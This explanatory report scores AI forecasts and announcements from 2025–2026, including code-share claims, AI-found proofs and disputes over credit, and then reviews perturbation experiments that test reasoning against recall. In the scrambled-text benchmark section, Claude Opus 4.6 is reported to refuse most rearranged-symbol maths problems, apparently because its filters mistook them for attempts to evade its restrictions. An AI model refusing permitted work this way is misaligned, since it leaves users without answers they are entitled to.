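In January 2026, a forecaster at the blog Planned Obsolescence gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by December, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Those odds implied about five successes by the end of the year. By August 13, AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad) and probably a third, writing a simple visual novel. It had arguably managed one of the harder ones, producing research fit for a top mathematics journal. No AI had organized a wedding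 for 100 guests. The forecaster concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, but acknowledged having picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favors AI. Two AI models helped with the scoring.

The eight statements in the table are a selection of famous ones, so the proportion of true ones means nothing.

| Date | Statement | Verdict by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
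| New Year 2025 | Gary Marcus: no system will solve more than 4 of 10 agreed tasks in 2025 | True |
| New Year 2025 | Marcus: hallucinations will continue to "haunt" generative AI in 2025 | True, but with no threshold |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | False on timing |
| August 2025 | Sam Altman: GPT-5 is like a PhD-level expert "in anything" | False if taken literally |
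| October 2025 | Kevin Weil: GPT-5 solved 10 unsolved Erdős problems | False, and withdrawn |
| Late 2025 | Marcus: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Undecided |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman: "Welcome to the AGI era" | No agreed test |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: its system solved the Navier–Stokes problem | True |

### "PhD-level" and "the AGI era"

OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-5 varied in caution within a few days. At a briefing before the August 7, 2025 launch, chief executive Sam Altman said that using it "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic", according to BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. At the launch, the description was "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* (2025). OpenAI's own post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's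 hands".

The briefing version of the claim describes an impression, which nobody can check. The launch version covers every field, so weakness in a few fields is enough to refute it. Humanity's Last Exam tests models on very hard questions from many academic disciplines. Taylor gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 37.2%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 had not done better. No human would be an expert in all those disciplines either, but Altman's claim was about "anything". A doctorate also requires several years of original research, and a good conversation is little evidence that a model can do that.

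The phrase "AGI era" is harder to score because it came without a definition of AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the phrase on September 3, 2026. Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its most quoted evidence was Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which ARC Prize did not accept as proof of AGI.

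Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known skeptic of language models, predicted in late 2025 that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. Brockman did so within a year, but whether that makes Marcus wrong about AGI itself also depends on how AGI is defined.

### Marcus's forecasts and a bet

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, got around the problem of defining generality by betting on ten specific tasks, with a panel of judges. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. The 54 forecasters on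 Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

The bet is still open, and the odds from early 2025 look out of date. One task is to convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check, which AI now does even with long and difficult ones. Two others are to write a Pulitzer-caliber book and an Oscar-caliber screenplay. The evidence on those favors Marcus, since the forecaster at Planned Obsolescence described AI agents' writing as still poor in August 2026. If AI fails both, it must succeed at all eight other tasks for Marcus to lose. These include making Nobel-caliber discoveries "with little or no human involvement", so the judges may have to decide whether people or AI made some of the discoveries of 2026.

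*25 AI Predictions for 2025* sorted its forecasts by confidence, and Marcus later counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. Taylor independently scored one of these, the forecast about the ten tasks, and agreed with Marcus. The forecast that there would be no AGI in 2025 also deserves credit, because Elon Musk had publicly guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of that year.

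Other predictions on the list were almost impossible to get wrong. Marcus predicted that copyright lawsuits, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would continue, but gave no rates. The hallucination forecast would be correct whether models made things up half as often as before or twice as often. A customer can learn from such forecasts that a problem will still exist next year, but not whether it will be small enough to tolerate. Marcus deserves credit for reviewing earlier predictions in the same post and admitting to being "flat out wrong about investors".

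### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei's forecast about code is more useful than most executives' remarks because it includes a number and a date. According to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said on March 10, 2025 that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away. He did not say whose code he meant or whether it included short, single-use scripts.

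If the forecast covered all programmers, it was wrong. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, about the prediction. Claude graded it an F, citing surveys suggesting that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but both figures were far below the forecast.

Read charitably, the forecast covers only Anthropic. Redwood Research estimated in October 2025, partly from conversations with employees, that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code. Some teams had reached 90%, and counting every useful throwaway script might have brought the whole company close to that figure. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic reported in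 a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

If these figures are comparable, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei's forecast, which had predicted three to six months. He was right about the direction but much too early. Redwood Research's revised estimate of 9 to 15 months was probably a little early too.

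Anthropic's informal statements repeatedly exceeded the measured share of code written by AI. In October 2025 Amodei called the 90% prediction "absolutely true" within the company, then narrowed this to "many teams" when the interviewer pressed him. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%". Four months later, the figure for merged code was just over 80%. Cherny may have been counting differently, so comparing the two figures requires knowing his definition.

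John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it. His post *Claim Chowder* (2026) instead concluded that 90% of the code written that day might well be AI-generated, but gave no measurement. It also argued that the forecast missed the more important fact that people were using AI to write programs nobody would otherwise have written.

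Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures reported by The Decoder. If Claude wrote seven-eighths of that code (87.5%), people were still writing as much by hand as before. The share of code written by AI can therefore reach 90% without AI replacing any human typing. It is also a poor guide to productivity, which researchers have to measure separately.

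### Mathematics from October 2025 to November 2026

Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogs hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

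Some criticism was also overstated. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But according to Bloom, GPT-5 found references, which identify the source of an answer rather than hide it. Finding a forgotten proof that the catalog's maintainer had missed is useful work, and Sellke's more careful wording would have described it fairly.

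Seven months later, on May 20, 2026, OpenAI made a similar announcement that was true. It reported that a model had disproved a belief about Erdős's planar unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years mathematicians had thought that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "Clearly impressive".

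On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unbounded speed in finite time while its total energy stays finite. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks. Very large terms in the equations must cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth. The official problem can be settled by proving any one of four statements, two that solutions always stay smooth and two that they can break down. OpenAI's result establishes both breakdown statements. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic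 released a heavily AI-assisted proof of breakdown with no outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

In theoretical computer science, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof contains a completely new construction. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that models only rearrange known arguments.

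*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The theorem concerns two nearly identical formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can quickly calculate the determinant of a large grid, but the proofs establish that no method using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent.

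All of these results from September to November have versions in Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. That is far less work than checking a long proof. The Lean versions also mean that readers don't have to take the results on trust, as readers of Weil's post had to do with the word "solutions".

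Experts in a survey discussed in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* had not expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until 2037. A failed forecast in Taylor's collection gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. It was wrong about the model and the year, but it missed the date by less than nine months, which was closer than the survey.

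### Who found the proof

OpenAI's own account of the Navier–Stokes work describes a good deal of human direction, which matters for whether a model found the proof unaided but not for whether the checked proof is correct. Staff began on September 1 after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, as well as easier problems. About 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a version for fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the new proof, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the answer 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

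The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, including published mathematics. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain, had developed a way to build a breakdown from an infinite cascade of well-behaved layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force could become too rough for the official problem. According to Quanta Magazine, both OpenAI and the pair of Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on this work and got past the remaining obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The AI contributed the step that they had not managed, which is much more than looking up an answer.

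Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products, among others, on closely related problems before publishing. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a research direction it learned about from their work, and whether private material in Codex had played a role. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed their specific user data. Altman said the two approaches appeared to be different.

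OpenAI said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no evidence proves the model was trained on the pair's private work. Both groups built on the same published method, so they could easily have reached similar ideas independently. Even if some hint had leaked, the agents proved more than the pair, who had a checked result for fluids without viscosity and only an unverified one for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

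Anthropic faced a similar dispute in biology that month. It announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

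If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents deserve less credit for the enzyme system, though the system is just as real. A Lean file cannot settle questions of credit like this one. To answer them, outsiders would need the full prompts, the agents' messages and a record of the training data. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, which would reveal how much staff had steered the agents but not what the model had learned in training.

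### How far to trust each kind of statement

The most trustworthy announcements include evidence that outsiders can check. A Lean proof is the clearest example, because it justifies confidence in the theorem even when people dispute how the proof was found. A figure in a securities filing is also more reliable than an executive's estimate in an interview, because a false filing has legal consequences. Comparisons between a model and a profession deserve little weight until somebody specifies the tasks. Amodei's example suggests that company leaders' dated forecasts are more reliable about the direction of change than about its timing, though one case is thin evidence for a rule. Skeptics' predictions that a flaw will persist are usually safe, so they are not very informative.

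The accuracy of a speaker's past claims is a poor guide to what current models can do. The verdict on "PhD-level" applies to GPT-5, which OpenAI has replaced several times, and forecasts made before 2026 are better evidence of the forecasters' judgment than of what GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 can do. A reader who dismissed OpenAI's claims about mathematics because of Weil's deleted post would have been right in October 2025 but wrong by May 2026.

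## Experiments that change the problem to separate reasoning from recall

Most questions that people ask a language model resemble something in its training data. Researchers use perturbation tests to measure how much the model's accuracy depends on that resemblance.

### What a drop in accuracy can mean

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 published questions correctly, working out 80 of those answers and recalling the other 10 from memory. Changing the numbers in the questions makes the memorized answers wrong, so the model's score falls to 80, and the ten-point drop measures how much of the original score came from recall.

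Treating a lower score on changed questions as evidence of memorization assumes that those questions are as hard and as clear as the originals. A model that memorized nothing might still fall from a score of 90 to 80 because the new numbers are harder to work with, or because the testers added an ambiguous clause and the model chose a reasonable reading they did not intend. Scores alone are not enough to tell whether memorization, harder questions or ambiguous wording caused the drop.

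A score that stays steady when the problems change is also ambiguous, because the model might have learned a template for a common type of question, such as "add up the parts and subtract them from the total". It would then pass a test that changes only the numbers, but fail when familiar wording describes a situation that needs a different calculation. Larger changes to a problem are therefore more informative, but they are also more likely to make it harder or less clear. Most of the arguments about these experiments are about that trade-off.

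### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known perturbation test is based on GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. By 2024 the strongest models solved about 95% of them. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2025, first released in October 2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, tested how much of that accuracy remained when the names and numbers in the problems were changed.

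They turned 100 of the questions into templates. In one original, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The question asks how many balls were in the tube (14). The template replaces Sophie, the nephew and the numbers with variables, and requires the parts to add up to the total. They generated 50 variants from each template, 5,000 questions in all, and tested 25 models. Four were from OpenAI, and the rest were open models with at most 27 billion parameters. The team also wrote harder versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant clause.

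| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models did somewhat worse on the plain variants, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Gemma 2 9B scored 88.6% with only the names changed, 83.1% with only the numbers changed and 79.1% with both changed. GPT-4o, the best model of the time, hardly changed, so the plain variants were weak evidence against its ability to reason. For models like GPT-4o, the paper's hypothesis that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" therefore depended on results from the harder versions.

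The extra conditions don't test that hypothesis well, because they also make the problems longer to solve. One question prices a phone call at 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that. The harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. Anyone who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them on the longer calculation. However, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored slightly higher on the harder versions than on the plain variants.

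The irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops in accuracy. In the paper's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the plain variants to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, lost more than 65 percentage points compared with ordinary GSM8K.

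Mirzadeh and colleagues think that the training data mostly contained problems in which every number matters, so the models learned to turn every number into an operation. One of their follow-up experiments complicates this explanation. Before asking a question with an irrelevant clause, they showed the model eight solved versions of the same question without the clause. Phi-3-medium's accuracy barely improved, from 29.4% to 30.2%. But Gemma 2B, which solves only 12.1% of GSM8K problems, rose from 4.7% to 48.3%, and Mistral 7B rose from 16.2% to 62.5%.

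Copying the solved examples gives the right answer here because none of them involves subtraction. The weaker models probably did copy them. Phi-3-medium apparently used the new clause, which was a mistake, but one that a system that only repeats the nearest example would not make.

### The 2026 re-examinations of GSM-Symbolic

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the plain variants on 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

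Długosz and colleagues did not retest GPT-4o mini, but its scores show why the statistics matter. It scored 95% on the original questions and averaged 91.7% on the 50 sets of variants, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The original analysis treated the 95% as exact and tested whether the average of the 50 sets differed from it. That average has a standard error of only about 0.3 points, so the gap looks very large by comparison. But the 95% also comes from a single set of 100 questions. If that set were one more set of variants, a score at least that high would occur about one time in twenty. Długosz and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty and doesn't count 50 versions of one question as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

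In the original experiment, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the typical set of variants. This consistency doesn't rule out luck, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would do worse on the variants.

That seems to be what happened, at least in part. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain systematically larger numbers, although the Apple team had written that the range did not increase significantly. In the original question about Sophie's toys, for example, the total is 62 and the answer is 14, but the published template draws totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200.

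To measure the effect, they took the base-10 logarithm of each number in a question and added them up, so each extra digit raises the sum by about one. The sum is 5.1 for Sophie's original question and 7.8 for a variant with 60 blocks, 45 animals, 80 rings and a total of 300. After they controlled for this sum, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

Długosz and colleagues also varied the prompt to find the cause of each model's drop. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short Python program and a computer did the arithmetic, so the model was probably making calculation errors. Gemma 2B's drop persisted when they reworded the solved examples but disappeared when the examples listed the given quantities under headings, which suggests that the model was matching numbers to the wrong quantities. The drops in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B appeared only with the original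 prompt, and large numbers did not explain them. The researchers could find no explanation for those two except patterns learned from the training data, so Apple's account is best supported for two of the 20 models.

A non-significant result does not show that there was no effect, since 100 original questions are too few to reveal a drop of a point or two. Eight of the 20 tests were significant, while chance alone would produce one on average. The analysis also left out the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the most striking result.

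An informal rerun in 2026 tested the effect of such clauses on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so the rerun needed new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting clause for each of 1,000 variants, and 945 were usable. On this full set, accuracy fell about as far as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then removed the clauses that it judged might reasonably affect the answer, which left 117. On those, the three models lost between zero and two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o had also taken the original test, so progress in AI can't explain the difference.

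One clause that passed the audit says that Luis took three unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later total. One that failed says that certain items cost €12 each in a sale the month before. This could leave a reader unsure which price to use, but a careful reader would probably ignore last month's price. The audit may therefore have removed difficult distractions along with ambiguous ones. An AI model flagged clauses as ambiguous, so the remaining clauses may be the ones that AI models easily ignore.

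A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% in the first. The two auditors often disagreed, but the drop in accuracy disappeared under both. With 117 questions and accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about four points either way, so a small effect could remain, but a drop of 32 points, like GPT-4o's in the original experiment, would have been obvious.

Unclear wording therefore looks like the main reason for GPT-4o's collapse, though the rerun can't confirm this for Apple's unreleased questions. Testing people on the same questions would be a better check than either audit. The kiwi question would probably still count against the models that got it wrong, because small kiwis still belong in the total.

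### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Another way to change a problem is to make it bigger. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (June 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose rules stay the same at every size. A model that has the method for a small version should, in principle, be able to use it on a large one. The team again worked at Apple, and several members had also worked on GSM-Symbolic.

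The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

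On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, starting at seven or eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although they were well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

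#### How small errors add up

Part of the collapse comes from the length of the solution, which roughly doubles with each extra disk. To move n disks, a player has to move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. The smallest number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, it solves the puzzle with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

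| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, so a model that uses the correct method but makes an error once in a thousand moves on average will fail most of the time. Its accuracy falls steeply as disks are added, even though its error rate per move stays the same. A person listing all 1,023 moves by hand would probably make a mistake too.

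This simple model fits DeepSeek-R1 rather well. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and the paper reports that R1's accuracy collapses at nine disks.

A constant error rate per move fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results much less well. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, its first wrong move typically came at around move 40, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but it solved it almost every time. Its error rate must have risen as the puzzle grew, so accumulated slips can't be the whole explanation.

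The team also ran R1 without the randomness that models normally use when choosing each token. If that randomness had caused the mistakes, R1 should have done better. It did slightly worse and failed at eight disks.

#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the experiment tested whether models could write out a long answer rather than whether they could reason. Each move takes about ten tokens, so listing the moves for 13 disks would exceed Claude's limit of 64,000. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

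The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much room they have. But cutting an answer short wouldn't produce an illegal move at around move 40. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models' training data probably includes many solutions. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but they do show that a user who needs the moves can get them by asking for code.

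Lawsen was clearly right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The original experiment had counted every failure on these impossible cases against the models. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that the models were already failing at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

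Lawsen also noticed that the block puzzle's instructions asked for the shortest solution, although the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so the models may have wasted effort on something that did not affect their scores.

#### The Spanish replication

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They ran each setting ten times.

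For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked the model for a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the previous one had reached. No answer came near the output limit, yet the model still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. The copies rarely broke the rules, but they moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

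This is strong evidence against the output limit as the explanation. It doesn't rule out accumulated slips, because one wrong move in any of the short answers still spoils the whole attempt. But the pair of models that went in circles made legal moves, so they seem to have lost track of the plan rather than just mistyped a step.

The results were very different on River Crossing, where Gemini, tested only on solvable cases, reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. The solution takes 197 crossings but repeats a simple pattern in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. A puzzle's size is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty, and Gemini could carry out nearly 200 steps without error if each was easy to determine from the last.

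The critics had good reason to reject the River Crossing scores, but Apple's finding about the Tower of Hanoi held up on a model Apple had not tested. Both experiments used 2025 models that could not run code, so they are poor evidence of what GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 would do. Even for the older models, they tested only one kind of reasoning, which is carrying out long procedures without the help of a program.

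### The same problem in scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed only how the text of each problem looks, which avoids the issue of larger numbers because the mathematics stays the same. They took the problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Some of the 13 changes reverse the order of the words or the letters in each word. Others alternate the words of two problems, or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explains how to undo each change.

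The leading closed models lost relatively little accuracy, an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the open models, Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%, and some models scored zero on particular changes. Simple word substitutions had little effect. Accuracy fell most when the changes broke words into separate letters or rearranged the text spatially.

Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, about as much as the weakest open models, but largely because it refused to answer most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions. The average alone makes Claude look far worse at reasoning than Gemini, but in most of its failures Claude had not attempted the problem. The refusals are still a defect for anyone who needs an answer.

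Scrambled text also adds a second task, since the model has to recover the problem before solving it. This is particularly hard for a language model because it reads tokens instead of letters, and scrambling turns a familiar word into a string of unfamiliar pieces. Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from reading the grid. The testers also counted an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, so lengthy decoding could leave a model too few tokens for the solution.

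The open models in the test had between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters, and some were already fairly old. The results therefore don't show that open models in general are more fragile than closed ones. Size and training may matter more than whether the weights are public.

A separate experiment removed the decoding and gave models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one request, scoring only the last. All the open models did worse on a problem after working through others, while the closed models were less affected. A model's own earlier text can interfere with its later work, even when the model can do each part on its own. This may help explain why Claude's error rate on the Tower of Hanoi seemed to rise with the number of disks. Such interference is a serious weakness in long tasks, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a method for solving them.

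### Problems without a published answer

Researchers can also write problems whose answers have never been published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists in neighboring fields much longer. Each has a definite answer, usually a number that is hard to guess.

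GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 problems right at an average cost of under $3 each. The organizers asked the experts for the hardest problems they could devise and kept those that AI could solve, so the collection wasn't designed to make models look good or bad. With 50 problems, a score of 98% is consistent with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

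Many of the problems are perturbation tests at research level. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed its conditions so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem starts from a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime and asks for a particular time in a four-dimensional version. The solver has to adapt the equations, which have no exact solution, and write a program to solve them numerically, with special care near the endpoints, where the equations break down. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day, even starting from the old calculation.

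A model seems unlikely to have gotten 49 such answers by recalling them. Some leakage is possible because a few contributors had used AI tools while working on their solutions, and Chandra and colleagues say they can't rule it out. But leakage would have to be very widespread to explain a nearly perfect score.

Another kind of recall clearly did help. Without web access, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each still solved 92% of the problems. Many of the solutions depend on formulas from specialist papers, so the models must have either learned much of that literature in training or been able to derive it again. Chandra and colleagues favor the first explanation. Astra seems to use both memory and reasoning on problems like these, as a physicist does who knows the relevant papers by heart and adapts them correctly.

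The balance between reasoning and recall can vary a lot between models. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, without tools, on two sets of derivations in theoretical physics. In the first set, the models had to derive published results. In the second, the testers had changed an assumption, so the models had to work out which of the published arguments still held. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 68% of the first set and 74% of the second. Qwen3.7-Max solved 52% of the first but only 19% of the second.

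We would expect Qwen's result from a model that relies heavily on familiar derivations. But the two sets contain different problems, so the drop also depends on how hard each set is. Sol's score makes it unlikely that the changed problems were much harder for all models, but they may have required skills in which Qwen was weaker for other reasons.

When four of the five models could use algebra software and search for references, they completed more of the changed problems, although the effect was small for Sol. Calculation errors, such as wrong coefficients, fell by nearly half, from 123 to 67 across the answers that the researchers could compare. Conceptual errors, such as using an argument that no longer applies, stayed at about the same level.

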